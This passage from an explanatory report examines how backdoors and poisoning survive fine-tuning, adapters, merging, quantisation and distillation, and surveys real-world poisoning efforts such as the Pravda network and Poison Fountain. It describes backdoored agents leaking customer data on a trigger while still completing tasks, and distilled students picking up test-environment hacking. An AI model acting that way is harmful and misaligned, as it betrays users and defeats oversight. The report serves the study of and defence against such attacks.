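L_b(θ − ηg_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η g_b·g_c

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and η for the learning rate. L_b is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably responds to the trigger as the attacker intended. The gradients g_b and g_c are the directions in which the backdoor loss and the clean loss rise fastest. Clean training reduces the clean loss by moving the parameters against g_c, from θ to θ − ηg_c.

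The dot product g_b·g_c determines how this step affects the backdoor. If it is positive, the step that improves ordinary performance also reduces the backdoor loss, so clean training strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, meaning the two gradients are at right angles, the step leaves the backdoor roughly unchanged.

How much of the backdoor survives should therefore depend on its initial strength and how directly clean training opposes it. The dot product was negative in all three models, which fits the fall in attack success. The 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor and the least opposition from clean training, and more of its backdoor survived than in the other two. Zhan and colleagues also compared variants of one poisoned model in which the product was close to zero. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success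 rate was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest.

This refines the idea that clean training mainly removes what its examples contradict. Because clean examples don't contain the trigger, they can weaken the backdoor only by changing parameters it shares with ordinary tasks.

The approximation holds only for small steps. Both gradients change over thousands of steps, so their starting values can't predict exactly how much of a backdoor will remain. But an attacker who controls a model before its release can make the backdoor much more likely to survive clean training.

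### Agents that kept almost all of it

Boisvert and colleagues found much less erosion in a similar test. They started with models trained to use customer-service tools, with half of the training examples poisoned, and models trained to browse the web, with a quarter poisoned. Hardly anyone could slip that much poison into another company's dataset, but an attacker who trains and publishes a model can use as much as they like.

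The researchers fine-tuned the tool models on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples. For the web models, they used the original training data with the poison removed, which they considered a strong defence. The attack success rate stayed above 90% for the tool models and at 100% for the web models.

In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues took a tool-using agent trained on data that was 5% poisoned and gave it three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate stayed at about 99.6%. The agent could leak a customer's data and still finish the task, so rewarding it for finishing did not discourage the leak, and task scores alone would not have revealed it.

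These backdoors may have survived so much better than those in the coding models partly because the coding models had more clean training. They went through their 5,000 recordings almost five times, and each recording contained a long series of actions. The share of poison does not explain the difference, since Zhan and colleagues also planted their backdoors with equal numbers of triggered and clean examples.

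The two teams also counted success differently. Zhan and colleagues looked at one action per session, while Boisvert and colleagues counted a whole task as a success if the agent leaked data at any point. If an agent met the trigger ten times in a task and had an independent 20% chance of leaking data each time, it would leak at least once in 89% of tasks (1 − 0.8^10). The backdoors in the two studies may therefore have been closer in strength than the percentages suggest. Testing this would require applying both ways of counting to the same model.

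Both studies also resemble an attacker publishing a poisoned model more than a reputable developer accidentally training on poisoned web pages. In the second case, the developer's post-training may have weakened the backdoor before a customer downloads the model. If weaker backdoors are easier to erase, as the comparison by Zhan and colleagues suggests, the customer's fine-tuning should remove more of what is left. Neither team tested that whole sequence.

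*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of coding agents, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can also let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer.

Later training can also change what a trigger does. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored agents to respond to a second trigger with a different action. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors, but in some of the others the old trigger began to set off the new action. Someone testing only for the old action would have wrongly concluded that the old trigger no longer worked.

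### Adapters

Many companies don't retrain the whole base model. They use an adapter such as LoRA, which leaves each matrix of base weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + BA

If the base model is poisoned, the poison therefore remains in W. A clean adapter may counteract it, but removing the adapter restores the original model and its backdoor.

The adapter itself can also be poisoned. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turned a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a filter for prompt-injection attacks. Adding 10 poisoned examples to the 546 clean training examples had no visible effect, but with 25, the filter labeled all 60 test attacks harmless whenever the trigger was present. The filter's accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.7%, the same as that of an adapter trained without poison.

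Adapters half as large, trained on the same 25 poisoned examples, let through only about 53% of the triggered attacks, although their accuracy on ordinary inputs was about the same. A larger base model, with 7 billion parameters, was easier to backdoor, and 15 poisoned examples were enough.

The backdoor also responded to phrases similar to the one used to train it. That phrase was a reference to one document in a numbered series of internet standards. The filter reacted to references to other documents in the series 96% of the time, and to similar references to other organisations' documents 17% of the time. A customer could therefore set off such a backdoor by accident with text the attacker never used in training.

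Anyone who used one of these adapters as published, with the base model it was made for, would get the backdoor at full strength. Lelle repeated the attack on other base models, but trained new adapters for each. This shows that several models are vulnerable, but not that the backdoor in one adapter would still work if someone moved that adapter to a different base model or combined it with other adapters.

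### Merging and quantisation

Developers can also combine models by averaging their weights, which is known as merging. Suppose two models come from the same base, and fine-tuning changed the weights of one by Δ_p, including the poison, and those of the other by Δ_c. An equal merge gives:

merged weights = base weights + ½Δ_p + ½Δ_c

Averaging a poisoned model's weights equally with those of one clean model halves the poisoned change, and averaging with three clean models reduces it to a quarter. The attack success rate may not fall in proportion. A strong backdoor might still work with half the change, while a weak one might stop working altogether. The clean model's own changes could also reinforce or oppose the backdoor, as further training could. Li and colleagues list surviving a merge as a possible aim of attackers, and note that people commonly share merged weights.

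Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. It rounds the weights without training on new examples, so it does nothing specifically to remove a backdoor. If a model keeps its ordinary abilities after rounding, a strong backdoor will probably survive too. Lelle's experiments offer a little support for this, because their base model was already quantised and the backdoors still worked. But they did not compare the same poisoned model before and after quantisation. Because rounding changes the weights, testing the original model cannot establish how the quantised version will behave.

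### Learning from a poisoned model's answers

Distillation adjusts a student model's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so the simplest way for it to pick up a planted behaviour is from answers that show it. If a teacher recommends one brand whenever a certain product comes up, every answer about that product becomes a training example for the same bias.

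The poison can pass between models even if they have different weights and sizes. In the web experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, the manipulated teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the student that learned from its recordings to leak data had 8 billion.

A backdoor with a rare trigger is harder to pass on in this way, because the teacher's answers will seldom show it. If the trigger appears in one of every million prompts, a fine-tuning set the size of the one used for Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model, about 2.27 million examples, would contain only about two answers with the planted behaviour. Even the simple backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo needed at least 20. If the trigger is a random string, the set will almost certainly contain no such answers.

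### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also pass on traits that aren't visible in the teacher's answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained a copy of the original model on those lists, and the copy came to prefer owls too.

The researchers also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters. The teacher takes one small training step, Δ_T, that gives it a new trait. The student then takes one small step, Δ_S, towards matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs, however unrelated to the trait. The theorem shows that, for small enough steps, the student does not move away from the teacher:

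Δ_S·Δ_T ≥ 0

The reason is easiest to see when the student's training minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. After the teacher's step, its outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. A step of gradient descent with learning rate α moves the student's parameters by about:

Δ_S = αJᵀJΔ_T

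Taking the dot product with the teacher's step gives:

Δ_S·Δ_T = α‖JΔ_T‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative. If it is positive, the student has moved partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, and the student's loss on the teacher's original training task also falls. Zhan and colleagues analyze a similar case, in which clean training strengthens a backdoor, but here the harmless-looking data come from a model that already has the trait.

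The theorem does not give the strength of the effect. It covers one small training step by each model, whereas real training takes thousands, and the overlap between the two steps may be too small to matter. The theorem also assumes that both models start with the same parameters. If the student starts with different ones, most of the difference between its outputs and the teacher's has nothing to do with the trait, and the teacher's step has no obvious counterpart among the student's parameters. Cloud and colleagues found little transfer through numbers between models that did not share a base model.

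*Beyond Owls* (2026) later extended the effect to behaviour with clearer security implications, reporting that students acquired a backdoor and a tendency to hack in a test environment for agents. A rare trigger therefore does not completely protect a student from a backdoored teacher. However, the transfer was sensitive to the exact setup, and the study presents its results as proof that such transfer is possible, not that it is common.

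*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a teacher's preference acts like a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that makes a trait more likely when researchers add it. On this account, the preference slightly changes the probability of everything the teacher writes, including numbers. The student learns the vector because it makes the teacher's text easier to predict.

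The study tested this by comparing preferences for different animals. Steering could not make the model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not pick up those preferences from a teacher either. Across all the animals, preferences that steering could produce more strongly also passed better to the student (a correlation of 0.75).

The student may also acquire a trait similar to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that related traits tended to pass to students together. As training continued, the effects on similar traits became more distinct. A tester who checks only for the teacher's exact trait may therefore miss a related one.

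### When the student is a different model

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million lists of numbers, which the researchers used to train two students, the same Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size. When asked for a one-word answer that could reveal the preference, the Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. The researchers ran each setting once, but found the same gap in repeated runs with 200,000 lists.

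The steering study may explain the gap. A model's own steering vector was more reliable than another model's at making that first model's text easier to predict. Much of the hidden signal therefore seems to depend on how a particular model represents a trait.

But the models do not have to share a starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the teacher's and student's initial weights, training text, the order of that text, size, and architecture, and found that none of these had to match for transfer to occur. This does not contradict the theorem, which identifies one situation that favours transfer and does not rule out others. The study also found that a trait can pass more easily from one model to another than in the opposite direction.

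Ordinary prose seems to carry hidden traits between models better than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between model families through natural language. It also cites work by Shah and colleagues that found numbers less effective than prose across different models. This may be because words have similar associations in many models. The finding matters for products because developers usually distil from written answers and code. However, most of the evidence on transfer between different models concerns simple preferences, such as a favourite animal.

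The routes differ widely in how much of the original effect they preserve:

| Route | Evidence | Typical loss of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning of a poisoned model | Zhan and colleagues; Boisvert and colleagues | 80–93% in coding models; less than 10% in tool and web agents |
| Reinforcement learning on clean tasks | Zhan and colleagues; Boisvert and colleagues | Little or none of what remained beforehand |
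| Poisoned adapter used with its intended base model | Lelle | None if used as published |
| Merging with a clean model | The arithmetic of averaging | Poisoned change halved in an equal merge; effect on behaviour varies |
| Quantisation | Backdoored adapters on a quantised base model, by Lelle | Probably small for a strong backdoor; no before-and-after comparison |
| Distillation from answers that show the behaviour | Boisvert and colleagues | Small; students leaked data in 92–100% of tasks |
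| Subliminal learning, same base model | Cloud and colleagues; *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Varies; students named cats in 57–80% of answers |
| Subliminal learning from numbers, different base model | *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Most of it; the student named cats in a few percent of answers |

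## How many products can one poisoned model reach?

The harm a poisoned base model can do depends partly on how many people build on it. For open-weight models, the best public evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By the end of November 2026 it hosted more than 3 million public models. More than 170,000 models were derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the site's autumn report. The figure was just over 100,000 in March, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026). Google's models had 82,506 derivatives in August, according to figures quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research.

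Few of these derivatives become products. About 86% of the public models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, and 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of all downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

Qwen is also a family of more than 460 models, so an attacker who poisoned one would reach only the models built from it, unless the poison also got into data shared with the others. The 170,000 derivatives average about 370 per Qwen model, but they are very unevenly distributed.

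Many models can depend on a few intermediate ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the documented relationships among 1.86 million models. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants. Developers made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, 5 by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. The other 128 all descended from two of the five fine-tuned models.

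A backdoor in IBM's model could therefore reach all 146, but if it disappeared from those two fine-tuned models, the 128 below them would not inherit it. An attacker could also poison one of the two and reach a large part of the family without touching IBM's model. A backdoor's chance of surviving falls with each generation. If each step had an independent 20% chance of preserving it, a model three steps from the base would have a 0.8% chance of carrying it (0.2³). The chance would probably be much higher in a chain made up mostly of quantised copies.

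### How concentrated is the choice of base?

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 mainstream open language models and the models people built from them. The share of new derivatives built on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's Llama family fell from 44% in August 2024, when it led, to 11% in February 2026. Alibaba released a new generation of Qwen that month, which may have raised its share, but Qwen had held at least 40% since May 2025.

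Qwen also accounted for about 46% of the downloads in this study, 942 million out of 2.04 billion. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen account only 4.6% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Its data include image and speech models, stop before much of Qwen's recent growth, and count each user at most once a day per model. A developer choosing a base model for a chatbot therefore faces a more concentrated market than the figures for the whole site suggest.

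Across all types of model, downloads became less concentrated after 2022, when thousands of people began adapting image generators, and started to become more concentrated again in 2025. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads since 2020. A later summary by Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same percentage to only 200 models, apparently because the researchers built their sample from the 200 most downloaded models of each week.

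Some apparent alternatives to Chinese models are themselves built on Chinese models. According to 华尔街见闻, most open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

Many users can also rely on the same few intermediaries for copies of models. In data from Longpre and colleagues, three groups that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. An attacker who took over one of these groups' accounts could tamper with copies of models from many developers, even if every original was clean.

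### What the counts miss

Download counts can greatly understate or overstate how much a model is used. A company may download a model once and run it on thousands of its own servers. Automated tests may download a small model repeatedly without anyone using it. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, whose tests fetch an old Meta model.

Counts of derivatives depend on developers naming the model they started from. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of the models they studied had a model card, the document that describes a model, and that a child model's card tended to be shorter than its parent's. Counts also depend on how a derivative is defined. In August 2026, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure for the same month.

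Commercial products built on open-weight models are often missing from these counts. One example is Composer 2, a coding model from Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Zhan and colleagues describe how Anysphere started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, then continued pretraining, did a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Anysphere disclosed the connection to Kimi only after releasing Composer 2, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

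Neither source reports a backdoor in Kimi K2.5. But if someone had found one before the disclosure, Cursor's customers would have had no reason to think it concerned them. It would also have been hard to tell whether Composer 2 still carried it, since training on clean data can remove much of a backdoor or almost none of it, depending on the backdoor.

The disclosure helped prompt an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) reported in November that American companies were already using Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use was hard to track. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

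The report's three case studies are Anysphere, the delivery company DoorDash and the rental platform Airbnb. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post that summarises the report, Airbnb's customer-service assistant runs on customised versions of Qwen and handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Yet all that use might add only a few downloads to Qwen's total. Sales records would not show the connection either, because Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one.

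The committees call the three companies illustrative, and these cases can't show how common such use is. The chairmen are mainly concerned about Chinese influence and dependence on Chinese suppliers, and they compare the models to Huawei's network equipment. The evidence of hidden reuse is relevant to poisoning wherever the base model comes from, but it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned these models.

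The largest omission is closed models, which companies use through a developer's servers without downloading them. Closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, according to research cited by Longpre and colleagues. A poisoned closed model could therefore reach more people than any model on Hugging Face, but outsiders have no comparable list of the products built on closed models.

### One shared base or a thousand separate ones

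An invented example helps to separate the effect of sharing from the effect of having many products. Suppose there are 1,000 products, every base model has a 1% chance of being compromised, and 20% of the products built on a compromised base keep the backdoor. The expected number of affected products is:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 2

The expected number of affected products is the same whether the products all share one base model or each has its own. But with one base, there is a 99% chance that no product is affected and a 1% chance that about 200 are. With separate bases, a few affected products are likely, but a large number is extremely unlikely.

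The table also includes a mixed case, in which 69% of the products share one base model and each of the others has its own. The 69% is Qwen's share of new derivatives in February 2026, used here only as an example of high concentration.

| | One shared base | 69% on one base | 1,000 separate bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number affected | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that any product is affected | 1% | 47% | 86% |
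| Chance that 100 or more are affected | 1% | 1% | Practically zero |
| Standard deviation | 19.9 | 13.8 | 1.4 |

The standard deviation measures how far the number affected typically strays from the average. Its square, the variance, depends directly on concentration:

variance = Npk(1 − k) + p(1 − p)k²N²H

Here N is the number of products, p is the chance that a base is compromised, and k is the chance that a product keeps the backdoor. H is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the bases' market shares, which Longpre and colleagues also use to measure concentration. H is 1 when every product uses the same base and 0.001 when 1,000 products each use a different one. With these numbers, the first term is 1.6 and the second is 396 × H, so nearly all the variation in the concentrated cases comes from products sharing a base.

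Sharing is worse in this example only if 200 simultaneous failures do more than 100 times the harm of two. That is plausible for a backdoor, because an attacker could use one trigger against all 200 products, and a customer who switched to a competing product might get the same backdoor.

The example also assumes that each product keeps or loses the backdoor independently. Products adapted with similar data and methods might all keep it or all lose it. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 products share one base and have the same outcome, there would be a 0.2% chance that all of them are affected, and the expected number of affected products would still be 2.

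### Attackers can choose their targets

Base models are unlikely to all have the same chance of being compromised. An attacker who wants to reach many products has more reason to infiltrate the developer of a popular model than the developer of an obscure one. If this raised a shared base model's chance of compromise from 1% to 3%, the expected number of affected products would rise from 2 to 6. Sharing a base model would then increase the average harm as well as the size of the worst case.

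This matters most when the attacker has to target one developer at a time, for instance by bribing a contractor or stealing an employee's password. Poisoned data posted on the public web is harder to aim at one developer, but it can reach several without extra effort.

### Separate bases can share the same poison

Two models from different developers can share no weights and still learn from the same web pages. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, two other public pretraining collections. Common Crawl's share of the tokens in Olmo 3's final training mix was lower.

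Many products can fail at once even if no two use the same base, because the bases may share training data. Counting only shared weights would miss this risk. Suppose that half of each base's 1% risk comes from poison in a shared crawl, and that this poison compromises either all 1,000 bases or none. There is then a 0.5% chance that about 200 products are affected together, which is half the chance if all the products used a single base.

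The same poison would not reach every model that uses Common Crawl. Developers take different snapshots, filter them differently and train on different amounts of what remains. The few pages with planted comments that passed Dolma 3's filters might not pass another developer's. However, developers share some tools. Dolma 3 and DCLM both use a program called Resiliparse to extract text from web pages, so a comment that survives extraction for one will often survive it for the other.

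A simple backdoor takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents regardless of the size of the training dataset, so the same few hundred pages might be enough to backdoor the models of every developer whose filters fail to remove them. No experiment has tested this across separately built datasets.

Developers can also train several models on the outputs of the same model. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees report that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of leading American models and replicate their abilities. A planted behaviour that appeared in those outputs could pass from a closed American model to an open Chinese one, and then to products that American companies build on it. Hugging Face's family trees record only the last part of this chain.

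Research on *algorithmic monoculture*, the widespread use of the same or similar systems, offers some evidence that shared data make separate systems fail together. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied whether companies that share data or models make mistakes about the same people. Their measure compares how often every company's system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

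homogenisation = observed rate of failure by every system ÷ rate expected if the systems failed independently

For example, suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their mistakes were independent, 1% of applicants would be wrongly rejected by both. If the actual figure is 4%, the measure is 4, because four times as many people as expected are rejected by both lenders.

Sharing training data made failures more similar in the study's experiments, but sharing a foundation model had mixed results. The first finding is a reason not to treat models as independent just because they have separate weights. The mixed results suggest that products built on the same base will not always make the same mistakes.

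The study examined ordinary errors, and a backdoor would be harder to find with this measure. Two products with the same backdoor could fail on completely different people in ordinary use but fail together whenever the trigger appeared. A low score on normal test cases would therefore be weak evidence that the risk of a coordinated attack is low.

### When sharing a base is safer

A popular base model attracts attackers, but its developer can also afford better protection. If that protection lowered the shared model's chance of compromise from 1% to 0.2%, the expected number of affected products would fall from 2 to 0.4. The worst case would still affect about 200 products, but it would be one-fifth as likely.

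Sharing therefore lowers the average harm if the shared base is less likely to be compromised than the bases people would otherwise use. No one has good estimates of either probability, so counting derivatives can't settle whether sharing reduces harm. More users may also mean more chances to notice a fault, but that helps little with a backdoor whose trigger ordinary users never type.

The case for sharing one model across products is strongest when the developer runs it on its own servers. The developer can then replace a faulty version for every product at once, much as OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. But a bad update can reach every product just as quickly.

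Repair time can matter as much as the number of products affected. In the invented example, 200 affected products have 600 product-days of exposure if the developer replaces the model after three days. If the products use downloaded copies and each owner takes 90 days to replace the copy, the total is 18,000 product-days. The second figure may be closer to reality for open-weight models, since the House committees warn that replacing derivatives of such models can take months of work.

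A fault in a widely used open-weight model can thus reach many products, and the model's developer cannot fix them all centrally. If Alibaba corrected a fault in Qwen, Airbnb's assistant would keep running the old weights until Airbnb installed the new version and repeated its own customisation.

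## Has data poisoning happened outside the laboratory?

People outside the laboratory are trying to poison AI models, but their success is much harder to establish because nearly all the evidence that poisoning works comes from researchers who planted the poison themselves. Establishing a real case requires separate evidence that someone tried to poison a model, that the material got into a training set, that it changed the trained model, and that users came to harm.

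A false answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of a changed model, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters and put the journalist first. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app was repeating the invented ranking. A day is too short for Google to collect the page, train a model on it and release the result, so the app must have found the page by searching, although the post's title refers to training data. Asking the same question with search switched off is the simplest way to tell whether a false answer comes from a search or from the model's weights, but most audits of real chatbots have not done this.

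### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. A French government agency exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model whose developers filtered the network out of their data. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year. The sites seem to have very few readers, and The Decoder reports fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them.

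That mismatch is the main reason to think the articles are meant for machines. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) quotes the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warning that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows the idea was circulating among propagandists, but it is not an admission by whoever runs the network. An attempt to influence chatbots is therefore likely, though the evidence is circumstantial.

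The quotation comes from *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries, and 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The 34 answers that cited a Pravda site all came from narrow questions that closely matched the network's stories, and none came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers blame *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so that a search finds mostly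 unreliable ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

The study by Alyukov and colleagues is small, since its 416 answers cover only 13 questions. The two explanations also overlap, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some data voids whether or not it tries to. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit these gaps would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas this one copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. That argument addresses the network's strategy but doesn't establish how much the volume of articles affects answers.

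A far larger audit supports the lower figure. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda. The rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

Questions chosen to target data voids give a very different result. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers to such questions, including answers that named the Russian source and warned the reader. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral stated it as fact in 48% and Claude in 28%, or about 34% and 20% of all their answers. One question was whether Russia had captured a village, which Russian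 state media had claimed only weeks earlier. The models had evidently retrieved recent news, so this is evidence about search and only weak evidence about their weights.

The Demos think tank tested claims from a single sanctioned Russian organisation and found a rate between these extremes. About one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Users therefore run a real risk of getting a false answer when they ask about an obscure event in the war, and a much smaller risk when they ask a general question about Ukraine. None of these audits measured what users went on to believe or do.

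### Has the propaganda reached training data?

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl for pages from the Pravda network. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data, but the evidence on the Pravda network shows only that its pages are available to developers, who may filter them out.

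The group also gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, the openings of known articles to test whether it would complete them from memory. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its material, so the test could not cover Pravda. The model completed an article by RT, Russia's state broadcaster, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. This doesn't prove that Meta left those pages out of the training data, because models memorise only a small part of the text they are trained on.

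Forty thousand pages is 160 times the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor. But there is also a large amount of accurate reporting about the war, and nobody knows how many documents containing false claims it would take to outweigh that reporting.

Larger counts are less reliable. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi found nearly 2 million documents from "Pravda" domains in Common Crawl's 2024 data, and about 29,000 in Nemotron, a filtered dataset from Nvidia. But the same domains already yielded thousands of documents in 2013, before the network existed. About two thirds of the documents whose language Brandizzi analysed were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and both countries have established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

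There is better evidence that Chinese state media have affected trained models. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) matched 3.1 million documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, to state-scripted news or to articles from a state app. These made up 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language documents. The researchers then gave an open-weight model additional pretraining on scripted news. The companion page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that after 6,400 documents, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's in roughly 80% of comparisons. General Chinese web text had a weaker effect, so the language alone does not explain the change.

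The additional training came last, so its documents may have had more influence than they would have had among trillions of other tokens. The evidence for commercial models is indirect. These models could complete distinctive phrases from state media, and they described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Messing, a co-author, repeated the tests on current models in 2026 and found that they completed the phrases even more often.

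This is probably the clearest real case of a government's writing changing models' output, but it does not fit the definition of data poisoning. China's state media write for human readers, and the study does not show that anyone wrote the articles to influence a model. A government that did want to influence models could learn from the result.

### Poisoning as protest

Some campaigns poison data openly. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links that lead AI companies' crawlers to faulty computer code. Its website calls machine intelligence "a threat to the human species" and says the project wants to damage it (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An anonymous member told The Register, a technology news site, that the participants work for major US AI companies and that regulation can no longer stop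 the technology because it is already available worldwide.

The member also said that Souly and colleagues' paper had inspired the project, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. That paper was about backdoors, whereas Poison Fountain's faulty code is meant to make models worse in general. If such damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, as Halder and colleagues found, a few hundred documents would do almost no harm in a dataset of billions of documents. Landymore reports that it is unclear how many sites have joined or whether developers can easily remove the code.

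A Reddit community devoted to poisoning also began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls it r/poison, while Reddit's spokesperson calls it r/poisonai. Its members posted an absurd story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and for a time the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI summary stating that he was dead. AdNews reports that the model absorbed the story, but a search summary can repeat a web page without any retraining. Reddit took no action against the community because it considered the posts obvious satire.

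Members' motives seem to vary. The community presents itself as a place to discuss data poisoning and AI companies' scraping of the web. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the wider movement's goal as making models so unreliable that people stop using them. In the Polish essay *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that manipulating these systems is often easy but doubts that it amounts to resistance against the exploitation of creative work. A false search summary may embarrass a company for a few days without making it harder to train on other people's writing.

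### Nightshade

Nightshade, a free tool that a University of Chicago team released in January 2024, lets artists change their pictures in ways that people barely notice but that mislead image generators. An altered picture might look like a dog to a person but have features that resemble a cat's inside the model. If a developer trains a generator on enough such pictures captioned "dog", it starts to draw cats when asked for dogs. In the team's experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, drew one subject.

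The effect depends on the developer not noticing the alteration. In 2025, researchers including a team at the University of Cambridge presented LightShed, a program that detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy in their tests and could largely remove them. Nightshade is therefore not reliable protection against a developer willing to use such a program. However, the Chicago team's stated aim was to make unlicensed training more expensive, and checking every picture adds some cost. It is unknown whether Nightshade has ever damaged a commercial model, because developers rarely disclose which pictures they used or why a training run went wrong.

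### Sabotage from inside

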